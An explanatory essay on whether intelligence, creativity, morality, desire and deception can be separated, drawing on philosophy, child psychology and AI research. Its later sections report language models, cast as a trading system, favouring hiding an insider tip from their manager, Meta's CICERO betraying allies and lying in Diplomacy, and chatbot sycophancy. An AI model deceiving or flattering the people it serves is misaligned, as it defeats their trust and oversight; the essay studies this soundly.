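# Whether intelligence, creativity, morality, desire and deceptiveness can be separated

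## What it means for two traits to be separable

Intelligence, creativity, moral concern, desire and the ability to deceive usually occur together in people, who ordinarily talk about each as a single thing. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether these traits are distinct, and whether each word covers one capacity or several. The question now has practical importance because engineers build systems that have some of these traits, to some degree, and may lack others. Anyone who predicts that a very intelligent machine will also be wise, ambitious or sly is making an assumption about which traits lead to others.

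A brilliant swindler sells shares in a copper mine that does not exist. He is quick with figures, invents convincing surveys and letters, knows what each investor believes and hopes for, and wants their money. He also knows that fraud is wrong but commits it anyway. He would be a worse swindler with a duller mind, but with the same mind and a stronger conscience he might have become a fraud investigator. We can't say which of his traits depend on one another until we define "depend".

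### Three senses of "separable"

Two traits are *conceptually separable* when someone can describe, without contradiction, a being that has one and lacks the other. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, W. V. Quine wrote that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps pick out the same animals but differ in meaning. Describing an animal with a heart and no kidneys involves no contradiction, even if no such animal has ever lived. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, is closest to a claim of this kind.

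Conceptual separability is easier to assert than to prove. Failing to find a contradiction in a description is a reason to think it conceivable, but *Conceivability, Possibility, the Mind-Body Problem* points out that this reason is defeasible, because further reasoning may reveal a contradiction. Some philosophers hold that it is "logically possible" for a machine to be physically just like a person and have no feelings. In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, Marvin Minsky (1998), a cofounder of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, replied that nobody could be sure of this without first proving that no theory of the brain could explain feelings, which was the point in dispute.

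Two traits are *statistically separable* in a given population when knowing an individual's level of one is little help in predicting their level of the other. Among adults of the same sex, for example, shoe size presumably doesn't predict who can sing in tune. The limiting case is independence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines as Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B). Short of independence, separability is a matter of degree, usually measured by the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 through 0 to 1.

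Two traits are *causally separable* when something can change one without changing the other. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, Saul Sternberg (2001) asks for one factor that changes process A but not B, and another that changes B but not A. (Neuropsychologists call a similar pattern in brain-injured patients a double dissociation.) One of his examples is the distinction between sensing and deciding in signal detection theory. Making a tone louder makes a listener better at hearing it. Paying her a bonus for every tone she detects makes her more willing to say yes when unsure, but doesn't change her hearing.

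None of these kinds of separability implies another. Hearts and kidneys are conceptually separable, but if Quine was right, every animal that has one also has the other, and an animal whose heart stops soon loses the use of its kidneys. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary both grow with age, so a child's height is a fair guide to her vocabulary, but teaching her words doesn't make her taller.

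Two things can also be causally connected without being correlated. A contraceptive pill may raise the risk of blood clots through its chemistry but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which can itself cause clots. If the two effects cancelled out, women would get clots at the same rate whether or not they took the pill, and the pill would seem to have no effect on clots. Inferring a lack of causal connection from a lack of correlation therefore requires an extra premise, usually called the Faithfulness Condition (Papineau 2025).

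Two traits can be conceptually tied without being statistically correlated. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines lying as uttering a sentence that one believes false, with the intention that someone else believe it. On that definition, no one can lie without the idea that other people have beliefs. But almost every adult has that idea, so learning that an adult lies doesn't help predict whether they have it. Someone can also stop lying without losing the idea.

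### What a correlation of 0.3 leaves room for

Suppose, for illustration, that cleverness and honesty are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.3. What fraction of the cleverest tenth of people are less honest than the median person?

This calculation measures both traits in standard deviations from the mean. The cleverest tenth begins at 1.28, and its average cleverness is the height of the normal curve at that point divided by the share of people beyond it, or 0.1755 / 0.10 = 1.755. With a correlation of 0.3, people at x on cleverness average 0.3x on honesty, so the group's average honesty is 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53. Individual honesty varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954. The median person, at 0, is therefore 0.53 / 0.954 = 0.55 of these standard deviations below the group's average. A normal curve has 29% of its area below −0.55, so about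 29% of the cleverest tenth are less honest than the median person. This shortcut treats everyone in the tenth as having the group's average cleverness; integrating over the whole tenth gives 29.2%.

Suppose the correlation between intelligence and honesty is 0.3. In a town of 1,000 people, about 29 of the 100 most intelligent would be less honest than average, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. Even at a correlation of 0.6, there would be about 10. So two traits can be correlated across a population while many people who are high in one are below average in the other.

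A correlation also describes only the population in which it was measured. Two traits may correlate in people because good nutrition, schooling and health improve both, or because one trait helps produce the other, and the correlation can be equally strong in either case. A link that comes from shared causes may be absent in a being with a different history, and is less likely to hold there than one in which a trait helps produce the other. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, a pattern psychologists summarize as a general factor, g, but that alone does not show that a being with other origins would have such a factor. A trait that never varies among people cannot correlate with their other traits. Because all people have wanted something, studies of them give no direct evidence of how a being that had never wanted anything would reason.

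The differently built beings that matter most here are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers make one in two broad stages. In *pre-training*, a large network of adjustable numbers repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text, whether the writer is a saint or a swindler. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant: developers train it further on a smaller set of sample answers (fine-tuning) and reinforce the answers that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. The stages don't divide neatly into one that supplies abilities and one that supplies character, because gains in ability increasingly come from post-training too, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article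 on the international scientific report of that name. Neither stage much resembles a human childhood, so language models may lack any links between traits that childhood creates.

### One-way dependence

Two traits can also be separable in only one direction, when the first can exist without the second but the second can't exist without the first. One equation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's model of a gas grill is flame = gas level × igniter. There is no flame without gas, but there can be gas without a flame if the igniter is off. Planned deception seems to depend on an understanding of other minds in the same way. A swindler must know what his investors believe in order to mislead them, but a good nurse uses the same understanding all day without deceiving anyone.

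Psychologists call this understanding *theory of mind*, and they have studied its link with lying mostly in children. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23. That is suggestive, but both abilities develop on their own as children grow and many things influence each, so the correlation does not show that one produces the other (South Carolina Public Radio, 2015).

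*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding et al., 2015) reports an experiment on whether teaching children to reason about other people's beliefs makes them lie. The Association for Psychological Science describes the procedure in *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. A child hid a candy under one of two cups. The experimenter asked where it was and took whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the candy only by lying. The researchers chose 42 children of about three who had told the truth in all ten rounds, and randomly assigned them to one of two six-session courses. One course was about quantities. In the other, the children found that a pencil box held no pencils and had to work out what somebody else would think was inside. Afterwards, the children who had practised reasoning about beliefs lied more than the others, and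 the difference lasted a month. This shows that teaching children to understand beliefs can be enough to make them start lying, at least if they already want the candy. The experiment doesn't show which part of the training caused the change.

A review, *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, goes further and makes theory of mind a requirement for any form of dishonesty. A strict requirement is compatible with a correlation as low as 0.23, because once a child understands enough, understanding more need not mean lying more. It is less clear how much understanding is enough. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Children lied more later on if they understood that people want different things and that others may not know what they themselves know,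 but understanding that people can hold false beliefs did not predict later lying. Lying also predicted later growth in one part of theory of mind, the understanding of how beliefs shape emotions, and Ding and colleagues reported in 2018 that training children to deceive improved their theory of mind. These findings are compatible with one-way dependence, which concerns only which trait can exist without the other, not whether practice at lying can improve a child's understanding of what other people think.

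One trait may also depend on another in one design but not in a different one. A gas grill normally needs gas to make a flame, but with the gas off, someone could still get a flame by pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. Similarly, a moth with bark-coloured wings fools birds without any notion of what birds believe.

Two traits can be distinct, in that their definitions differ, without being independent. *All the Following are Distinct* (Gianluca Calcagni, 2024) lists consciousness, emotionality, intelligence, personality, creativity and volition as properties that might in theory operate independently in an artificial being. Yet it defines creativity as intelligence measured against the goal of making artefacts, and makes consciousness a requirement for emotionality. Under these definitions, a being cannot have emotions without consciousness.

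### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The three-year-olds wanted the candy but lacked the means to get it. Most adults have the means but differ in how they use it. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* notes that some people tell the truth whatever the payoff, and others always lie. A *capacity* is what a system can do when it tries or is made to, and a *propensity* is what it tends to do when nothing forces it. "Deceptive" can mean either. One successful fraud proves the capacity to deceive, but a spotless record may reflect inability, scruples or a lack of opportunity.

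Tests of AI systems run into the same trouble. A system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate will tend to do worse at persuasion tasks, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, observe, and its low score would look like a lack of skill. They argue that the two kinds of trait need different mathematics. More of a capacity does no harm, so the standard model from test theory lets the chance of success climb steadily with ability:

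P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the climb, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. The researchers therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, with a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

P = A × σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

The factor A scales the peak to 1. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance of $500, a timid one takes the certain $10, and only someone in between takes the 50% chance of $30, which is worth the most on average. If U goes to infinity, so that no amount of the trait is too much, the formula becomes the one for capacities.

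To test the model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to raise or lower traits such as risk aversion in language models from six families. They chose questions easy enough that ability would not determine the answers. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and capacities and propensities together predicted it better than either did alone. Because the prompts induced these propensities, the result supports the measuring scale more than it supports any claim about how language models tend to behave without such prompts.

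### One word, several things

All of this assumes that a word like "creativity" names one trait with a definite boundary. Minsky thought that most words for the mind do not. He compared "consciousness", "learning" and "memory" to suitcases that people fill with processes they cannot yet explain and then treat as single objects. He guessed that "consciousness" covers 40 or 50 different mechanisms. If "creativity" is also a suitcase word, there is no single answer to whether it can be separated from intelligence, because some of the processes it covers might be separable and others might not.

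Words for traits like these can lead to two mistakes that psychologists have named. The *jingle fallacy* is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the *jangle fallacy* is assuming that two things are different because their names differ. Wikipedia traces the jingle fallacy to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1904. It credits Truman Kelley with naming the pair in 1927, when he complained that people treated "achievement" and "intelligence" as different although the evidence showed a large overlap. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) quotes Jack Block's remark that the jingle fallacy suggests agreements that do not exist, while the jangle fallacy creates useless redundancy.

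Either mistake can spoil a finding about separability. Suppose one researcher measures "deception" by fibs in a candy game and another by years of false accounting. If only the fibs correlate with theory of mind, the results will seem to conflict, though the researchers studied different things. With a jangle, two questionnaires with different titles measure nearly the same thing, so their scores correlate strongly and readers conclude that two traits are related when there is only one.

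How well human psychological terms fit machines is an open question. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) published scoring guides and test questions for 28 propensities, many of them from human psychology. They distinguish the *need* for power, a tendency to seek personal impact or control, from power as a *value*, the tendency to treat status and control as desirable ends. Research on people does not treat the two as interchangeable, but they write that whether the distinction holds for artificial agents "remains to be shown". To check the questions, which one language model had written, they had another judge which levels of the propensity would lead to the right answer. Its judgments matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and to within one level at each end for 83.2%. This check tested the questions' labels without measuring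 any AI system's propensities, so it does not settle whether the distinction holds.

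## What the words creativity, morality, desire and deception cover

One way to find out whether a word names several traits is to ask whether a being could meet some of the requirements in its definitions without meeting the rest. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed rival definitions of creativity, morality, desire and deception, and a machine can satisfy one definition of a word but not another.

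### Creativity

Most psychologists define creativity as the ability to produce things that are new and valuable. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, who called this the standard definition in a 2012 article, traced it to the 1950s. Novelty and value can each occur alone. A page of random letters is almost certainly new, but it is worthless. A photocopy of a good map is useful but not new.

Novelty also depends on whom we compare the maker with. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished between ideas that are new to the person who has them (psychological creativity) and ideas that nobody has had before (historical creativity). Srinivasa Ramanujan worked largely alone in India before 1914. G. H. Hardy, who later worked with him at Cambridge, estimated that about two thirds of Ramanujan's best work from India rediscovered what European mathematicians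 already knew. The rediscoveries presumably took as much talent as the rest. So historical creativity depends partly on what other people have done, and two minds that work in the same way can differ in it. Psychological creativity is a better candidate for a trait of a person or a machine, but it is hard to establish in a language model because almost any idea may have appeared in its training text.

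Boden also sorted creative ideas by how people reach them. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. *Exploratory* creativity produces something new within an accepted style or set of rules, as when a composer writes another fugue. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Boden's examples include the geometries that drop Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and Arnold Schoenberg's music without a home key.

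We can easily describe a program that writes good fugues but never breaks the rules of fugue. It is harder to describe a system that can transform a style but can't explore one, since changing rules to good effect seems to require knowing what they allow. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued in 2006 that transformation is a kind of exploration, through a larger space in which each point is a set of rules. If he was right, a system that explores well might begin to transform styles once it could search through rules as well as fugues.

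Some philosophers think that novelty and value are not enough to make something creative. Heat and pressure underground can make unique and valuable diamonds, but few people would call the Earth's mantle creative. Berys Gaut argued that a creative product must come from an agent who makes it in the right way, and not by luck or by mechanically following a routine. A decorator who trips over a pot of paint and leaves a beautiful splash on the wall gets no credit for it, even though the splash is new and valuable. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes also made agency a condition in *Attributing Creativity* (2018). Boden, by contrast, was willing to call biological evolution creative.

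Whether a machine can be creative depends on which definition of creativity is right. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game astonished expert commentators, and AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. The move was new and helped win the game, so it was creative by the standard definition. AlphaGo chose the move by looking ahead at where it might lead, not by luck. If an agent is anything that selects actions by their expected results, AlphaGo also passes Gaut's test.

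*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines agency more strictly, as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. Shkolnikov is willing to attribute such objectives to bacteria and the Venus flytrap, but knows of no experiment that has established one in a language model. If creativity requires agency of this kind, then nothing can be creative without something like a desire. But that link comes entirely from the definition, and it wouldn't prevent a machine with no aims of its own from writing a good novel. The standard definition of creativity is enough for predicting what machines will produce, though deciding whether a machine deserves a prize may require Gaut's.

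### Morality

When we call someone moral, we may mean that she knows her society's norms, judges acts right or wrong, feels sympathy or guilt, is motivated by her judgements, acts well, or can answer for what she does. People often have some of these traits without the others. An anthropologist can learn which foods a religion forbids without judging that it is wrong to eat them. A swindler can correctly judge that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. A shopkeeper may give correct change only because cheating would lose him customers. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, but helps him out of sympathy. A three-year-old may comfort a crying friend, although no one would yet hold her responsible for failing to do so.

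Something like moral feeling can appear before moral judgement does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes an experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues (2007), who showed babies a puppet trying to climb a hill while a second puppet helped it up and a third pushed it down. When the babies could reach for the helper or the hinderer, they preferred the helper. They couldn't yet talk, so they can hardly have judged that helping is right.

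Philosophers disagree most about whether moral judgement can exist without moral motivation. Many think that someone who sincerely judges an act wrong must be at least slightly moved to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes a puzzle this raises. If moral judgements motivate by themselves, and judgements about matters of fact never do, then moral judgements don't seem to be about facts, and it is hard to see how there could be moral knowledge. Other philosophers reply that an exhausted or deeply depressed person can see that she ought to help and feel no motivation to do so. Psychopaths interest these philosophers partly because they may be real examples of judgement without motivation.

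Even moral judgement involves both quick intuition and deliberate reasoning. Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex while taking every precaution against pregnancy. Many condemned it, saying a child might have birth defects. When he reminded them that there would be no child, they kept the judgement and said they couldn't explain it. Haidt inferred that people make moral judgements in a flash and find the reasons afterwards. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most moral psychologists now think that people make many everyday judgements this way, but can also reason their way to new ones when a case is hard or someone argues with them.

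### Is moral judgement one thing?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley (2014), in *Are moral judgments unified?*, argue that moral judgements have nothing important in common that other judgements lack. This matters to anyone who studies a few of them. A psychologist who asks people about runaway trolleys and then draws conclusions about "moral judgement" is assuming that judgements about trolleys resemble those about incest, tax evasion and pork. They examined six features that might justify the assumption:

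- content, or what the judgements are about
- phenomenology, or how it feels to make them
- force, such as the power to override other considerations
- form, such as applying to everyone in the same position
- function, or what making them does for people
- brain mechanisms

They found that none of the six unifies moral judgement, and recommended studying smaller, carefully defined groups of judgements.

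Moral judgements vary in content. People have moralized diet, sex and clothing as well as murder and theft. It is hard to explain all these judgements as being about harm, since, as Sackris and Larsen (2023) point out in *Are there "Moral" Judgments?*, it takes "mental gymnastics" to find a victim of masturbation. The feelings involved vary too. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Is moral phenomenology unified?*, contends that no single experience is common to judgements about harm, hierarchy, reciprocity and impurity. A description broad enough to cover them all, such as a sense of what is fitting, also covers non-moral experiences, and narrowing it to exclude those leaves out some of the moral ones.

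Most of the brain evidence comes from scanning. In studies from 2001 and 2004, Joshua Greene and colleagues compared "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five people, with "impersonal" ones, such as diverting the trolley with a switch. The personal dilemmas produced relatively more activity in areas associated with emotion, and the impersonal ones in areas associated with reasoning. Sackris and Larsen cite further work suggesting that positive and negative moral verdicts may rely on separate systems, and that the areas involved all have other functions. This is good evidence against a dedicated moral organ in the brain, but weaker evidence that the judgements are of different kinds, because, as Sackris and Larsen concede, different processes can have similar products. For example, people can do a sum in their heads or on paper and arrive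 at the same belief.

Sinnott-Armstrong (2017), in *The Disunity of Morality*, compares morality with memory. Psychologists once treated memory as one thing, but they now distinguish remembering that a bat is a mammal (semantic memory), remembering seeing a bat yesterday (episodic memory) and remembering how to ride a bicycle (procedural memory). Memories aren't all about the past either, since people remember that they have a meeting tomorrow. The patient H. M. lost most of his episodic memory after brain damage but kept much of the other two kinds. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that neuroscientists made progress once they stopped looking for a neural basis of memory in general, and he expects the same for morality. The comparison is helpful, but the case for dividing memory rests on patients who lost one kind and kept another, and a difference between two brain scans doesn't show that kind of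 loss.

Victor Kumar replied that moral judgement is one kind made of several linked parts. In his view, it combines a belief with an emotion. He holds that people who judge an act morally wrong think its wrongness is serious, applies in other places and times, doesn't depend on what any authority says, and is objective, so that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. None of these four features is strictly necessary. They form what philosophers of science call a *homeostatic property cluster*, a set of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Biological species are the usual example. A three-legged dog is still a dog, and biologists can generalize about dogs even though no list of traits fits every one.

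Kumar drew the four features mostly from experiments in which psychologists asked people, including children as young as three, about different kinds of wrongdoing. The children typically said that hitting someone is worse than chewing gum in class, and that hitting would still be wrong in another school or if the teacher allowed it. Judith Smetana (1985) tested the clustering more directly. She gave actions made-up names, such as "piggling", so young children couldn't rely on what they already knew about them. When she told the children that such an action was wrong both at home and at school, they tended to infer that it was also seriously wrong, and that it would be wrong whatever an authority said.

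Critics have looked for exceptions. Daniel Kelly and colleagues found in 2007 that people thought it wrong for a naval officer to whip a sailor today but often thought it had been acceptable 300 years ago, so they did not seem to think it was wrong at all times. Kumar answered that the same rule against harm may have applied then but been outweighed by the need for discipline at sea. He also said that a few exceptions don't refute a claim about which features usually occur together, and that he would need to see clear moral judgements that lacked several of them.

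Sackris and Larsen offer "You shouldn't smoke" as a moral judgement that is neither very serious nor independent of authority, since most people rely on health warnings. This seems to confuse two kinds of authority. A surgeon general can tell people that smoking is harmful, but smoking wouldn't become harmless if he changed his mind. Sackris and Larsen also cite Galileo's judgement that the Earth goes round the Sun, which had all four of Kumar's features but wasn't moral. Kumar can reply that the features are meant to distinguish moral wrongs from other wrongs, and Galileo wasn't judging anything wrong. A better counterexample is the rule against touching a hot stove. As Sackris and Larsen note, a four-year-old would probably think the rule holds everywhere, whatever adults say. Kumar could exclude it only because he also assumes that morality concerns how people treat one another, which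 makes content part of the definition again.

The two sides disagree less about separability than one might expect. Kumar thinks the features go together because of how human minds develop and work, not because it would be contradictory for one to occur without the others. One proposal is that emotions bind them together in childhood, and a language model has no childhood. A model that condemns fraud in every conversation has learned the norm and can perhaps apply it to new cases. Even if Kumar is right about people, showing that the model also has the emotion and the motivation would require separate evidence.

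### Desire

A father who wants his daughter to get into medical school does things that might help, such as paying for a tutor. He is delighted when she passes an exam. He also learns from the outcome, so that whatever he did before the good news becomes more of a habit. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder called these three aspects of desire motivation, pleasure and reward. "Reward" here is a technical term for whatever drives a certain kind of learning, whether or not it feels good. Schroeder thought reward is the essence of desire. On his theory, to want something is to represent it in a way that makes it drive this learning, and motivation and pleasure are usual effects of desire.

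More philosophers have treated motivation as central to desire. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, quote Robert Stalnaker's well-known formula, in which wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This definition doesn't require any feeling. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that cannot act but care about the weather, hope for sunshine and are disappointed by rain. They seem to want things, though they have no disposition to do anything. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or news and gets no pleasure from turning radios on; he is simply disposed to do it. Quinn doubted that this disposition gives the man any reason to turn radios on, and arguably the man doesn't really want them on either.

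A chess program may have only the first of Schroeder's aspects. Suppose it learned by trial and error, with each win strengthening whatever had led to it, and its developers have since fixed its settings. It still chooses moves that tend to bring about checkmate, so on a theory like Stalnaker's it wants to win, if it has beliefs at all. If desire requires pleasure, we have no reason to say that it wants anything. More strangely, on Schroeder's theory the finished program seems not to want to win, because winning no longer drives its learning. For someone who has to play against it, the motivational sense is the one that matters. But someone who asks whether the program minds losing is asking about pleasure, which we can't determine from its moves.

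Theorists disagree about how much behaviour shows even about motivation. Park and colleagues argue that beliefs and goals are often the best explanation of what AI systems do, and that this is a reason to think the systems have them. But they acknowledge that other theorists require more. Jerry Fodor, for example, said a system must have inner states that represent the world and cause behaviour in roughly the way common sense says beliefs and desires do. Others think language models merely play characters, so any desire in a conversation belongs to the character.

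An attributed goal can be tested. A system that wants money should stop doing whatever begins to lose money. Shkolnikov gave two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the role of a trading system called Alpha and told them in some runs that their objective was to maximize quarterly returns. Alpha had traded on a secret tip and then had to answer a question about it. When hiding the tip protected the profits and the question had a positive framing, the instruction to maximize returns made the models lean more towards hiding it, by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. When hiding the tip would forfeit the profits, the instruction should have made them lean less towards hiding it, but it still made them lean more, by 3 and 4 points. The models seem to have been acting the part of a ruthless trader at least as much as pursuing the trader's goal. Shkolnikov treats this comparison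 as exploratory because the models failed checks of whether they were tracking the payoffs.

Desires also differ in whether people want something for its own sake or as a means to something else. The swindler wants his investors' trust only to get their money, and would stop courting them if he could get the money without it. An assistant program may be just as persistent in looking for cheap flights, but if it is looking only because a user asked, it has no reason to continue once she changes her mind. A program whose final goal was to find cheap flights would have a reason to go on, though the two programs might behave identically until the user told them to stop.

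### Deception

Lying and deceiving are distinct even in people. Under the traditional definition, a liar must intend that someone believe him, but he need not succeed. The philosopher Roy Sorensen defined lying more broadly, as asserting what one does not believe. A student who was filmed cheating may deny it to a dean who has seen the film, with no hope of changing the dean's mind. By Sorensen's definition, he lies without trying to deceive. People can also deceive without lying. Kant described someone who says nothing but packs his luggage so that observers will think he is going on a journey.

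Both cases involve someone who knows what he is doing, but biologists need a definition that doesn't require this. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* answer the flashes of males of another genus, *Photinus*, with the flash that a *Photinus* female would give. When a male comes down to mate, the *Photuris* female eats him. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki define deception in a way that fits such cases. An animal responds to a signal in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal had its usual meaning, but in this case it doesn't. The flash usually means that a female of the male's own kind is waiting. This is functional deception, and it requires no idea of another mind. Some orchids deceive in this sense although they have no mind. Their flowers look and smell like female bees, so males try to mate with them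 and carry off pollen.

Park and colleagues similarly define deception in AI systems as regularly causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They don't require the system to have beliefs or goals, because it is controversial whether AI systems have them. One of their main examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, told England that it would help if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that they could attack. In another game, after going offline for ten minutes, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

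Park and colleagues also count less obvious cases as deception. Chatbots often agree with whatever a user seems to believe, and language models repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking one's knuckles can cause arthritis. Both qualify because training has made the systems please people or imitate text instead of telling the truth. The definition therefore covers both copied errors and CICERO's double-dealing, so knowing that a model "deceives" in this sense tells us very little about whether it can plan a betrayal. The broad definition may still be right for a regulator, since a false belief can do harm whatever produced it.

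In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) define deception more narrowly, as one agent's attempt to mislead another with untrue information. They warn against reading too much into suggestive behaviour, citing attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Nim produced a string of 16 signs that repeatedly demanded an orange and had none of the structure of a sentence. The researcher Herb Terrace found from his recordings that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

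Shkolnikov makes a similar point with a machine that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and hide the trade. If it then does so, its behaviour looks deceptive, but it did not hide the trade in order to mislead anyone. He uses "deceit" only for cases where a system misrepresents what it knows, intending both to mislead and to achieve some objective. Someone else can set the objective, as when an employer tells someone to lie.

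Shkolnikov's preprint, published in September 2026, separates several steps between a false statement and deceit in this sense. A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a score, and a separate procedure picks one, often partly at random, so a false statement may not be the one the model scored highest. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen an equipment log and asked a yes-or-no question about it. When the procedure could pick the false answer, about one answer in five was false, including some where the model had scored the true answer higher.

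A model may also later report a choice it never made, which can make it seem to change its story. In one experiment, models were told to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". A model's state depends only on the text so far, and that text was the same in every run, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. Yet when asked which option they had chosen, the models named different ones across runs. When a secret choice was instead written into the conversation, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

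Another experiment came closer to deceit. The trading system had to tell its manager, Amy, whether it had received non-public information. In some runs Amy already knew, so hiding the tip could not mislead her. With the payoffs held neutral, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not know. The models' preference therefore depended on what the listener knew, which would not happen with coins or ordinary mistakes. The effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with a positive framing, but 8 and 1 with a negative one.

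Finally, Shkolnikov asked where the strategy came from. Giving the models an objective and a reason to hide the tip had much less effect than also telling them how to hide it, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. He acknowledges that this doesn't show the models couldn't have devised the tactic themselves. He also couldn't rule out that any deceptive strategy they did produce came from their training text.

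The table compares some of these cases. Its last column shows whether the aim belongs to the deceiver. Neither functional deception nor Shkolnikov's "deceit" requires that it does.

| Case | Misleads others? | Does misleading them serve some outcome? | Does it depend on what the target knows? | Is the aim the deceiver's own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tossing machine | Sometimes | No | No | No |
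| Bee-like orchid | Yes | Yes, pollination | No | No, it has no aims |
| CICERO | Yes | Yes, winning | Apparently | Disputed |
| Gemma and Qwen as Alpha | They favour answers that would | Not settled | Yes | Not established |
| The swindler | Yes | Yes, money | Yes | Yes |

The requirement that a strategy originate in the system is hard for anyone to meet. A swindler who learned his whole technique from an older swindler still deceives his investors. It makes more sense to ask what a system will do with a strategy once it has one. These experiments come from one independent researcher and cover two models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to others. Whatever the effect sizes, a system can regularly mislead people without tracking what they know, and it can track what they know without having any aim of its own.

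Definitions that require intention have a further difficulty, because people's judgements about intention depend partly on their moral judgements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe that used two versions of a story. In both, the chairman of a company approves a profitable programme and says that he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said that he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, 77% said that he had not helped it intentionally. If people judge machines in the same way, they may see an intention to deceive in a chatbot's harmful falsehood and an innocent mistake in a harmless one, even when the same process produced both.

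### Can description and evaluation come apart?

Much of this depends on separating knowledge from concern. It seems that a being could know everything about right and wrong and not care at all, but some philosophers think moral language doesn't allow such a clean division. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called words such as "treachery", "brutality" and "courage" *thick* because they both describe an act and give people a reason to avoid or admire it. Words such as "right" and "good" are thin by comparison, since they evaluate an act but barely describe it.

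The word "cruel" both describes an act and condemns it, and the description is hard to state separately. "Causes suffering" doesn't match it, because a dentist causes suffering without being cruel, and a guest who smirks throughout a nervous person's speech may be cruel while causing very little. More careful descriptions tend to have exceptions too. John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that we have no reason to expect any purely descriptive rule to pick out all the acts people call cruel. Someone who couldn't see the point of condemning cruelty might memorize old examples but would not know how to classify a new one. If McDowell is right, a being with no moral understanding would also lack some knowledge, however intelligent it was.

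"Honest" has the same difficulty, and CICERO shows how it can matter to engineers. According to Park and colleagues, Meta trained the program to send messages that accurately reflected the actions it expected to take. This is a sensible descriptive substitute for honesty, but it leaves out part of what people value in an honest partner, which is that his promises still bind him after his plans change. People would soon stop calling someone honest if he truthfully said he planned to keep an agreement, then broke it as soon as that became convenient. CICERO repeatedly abandoned its allies when the alliances stopped helping it win.

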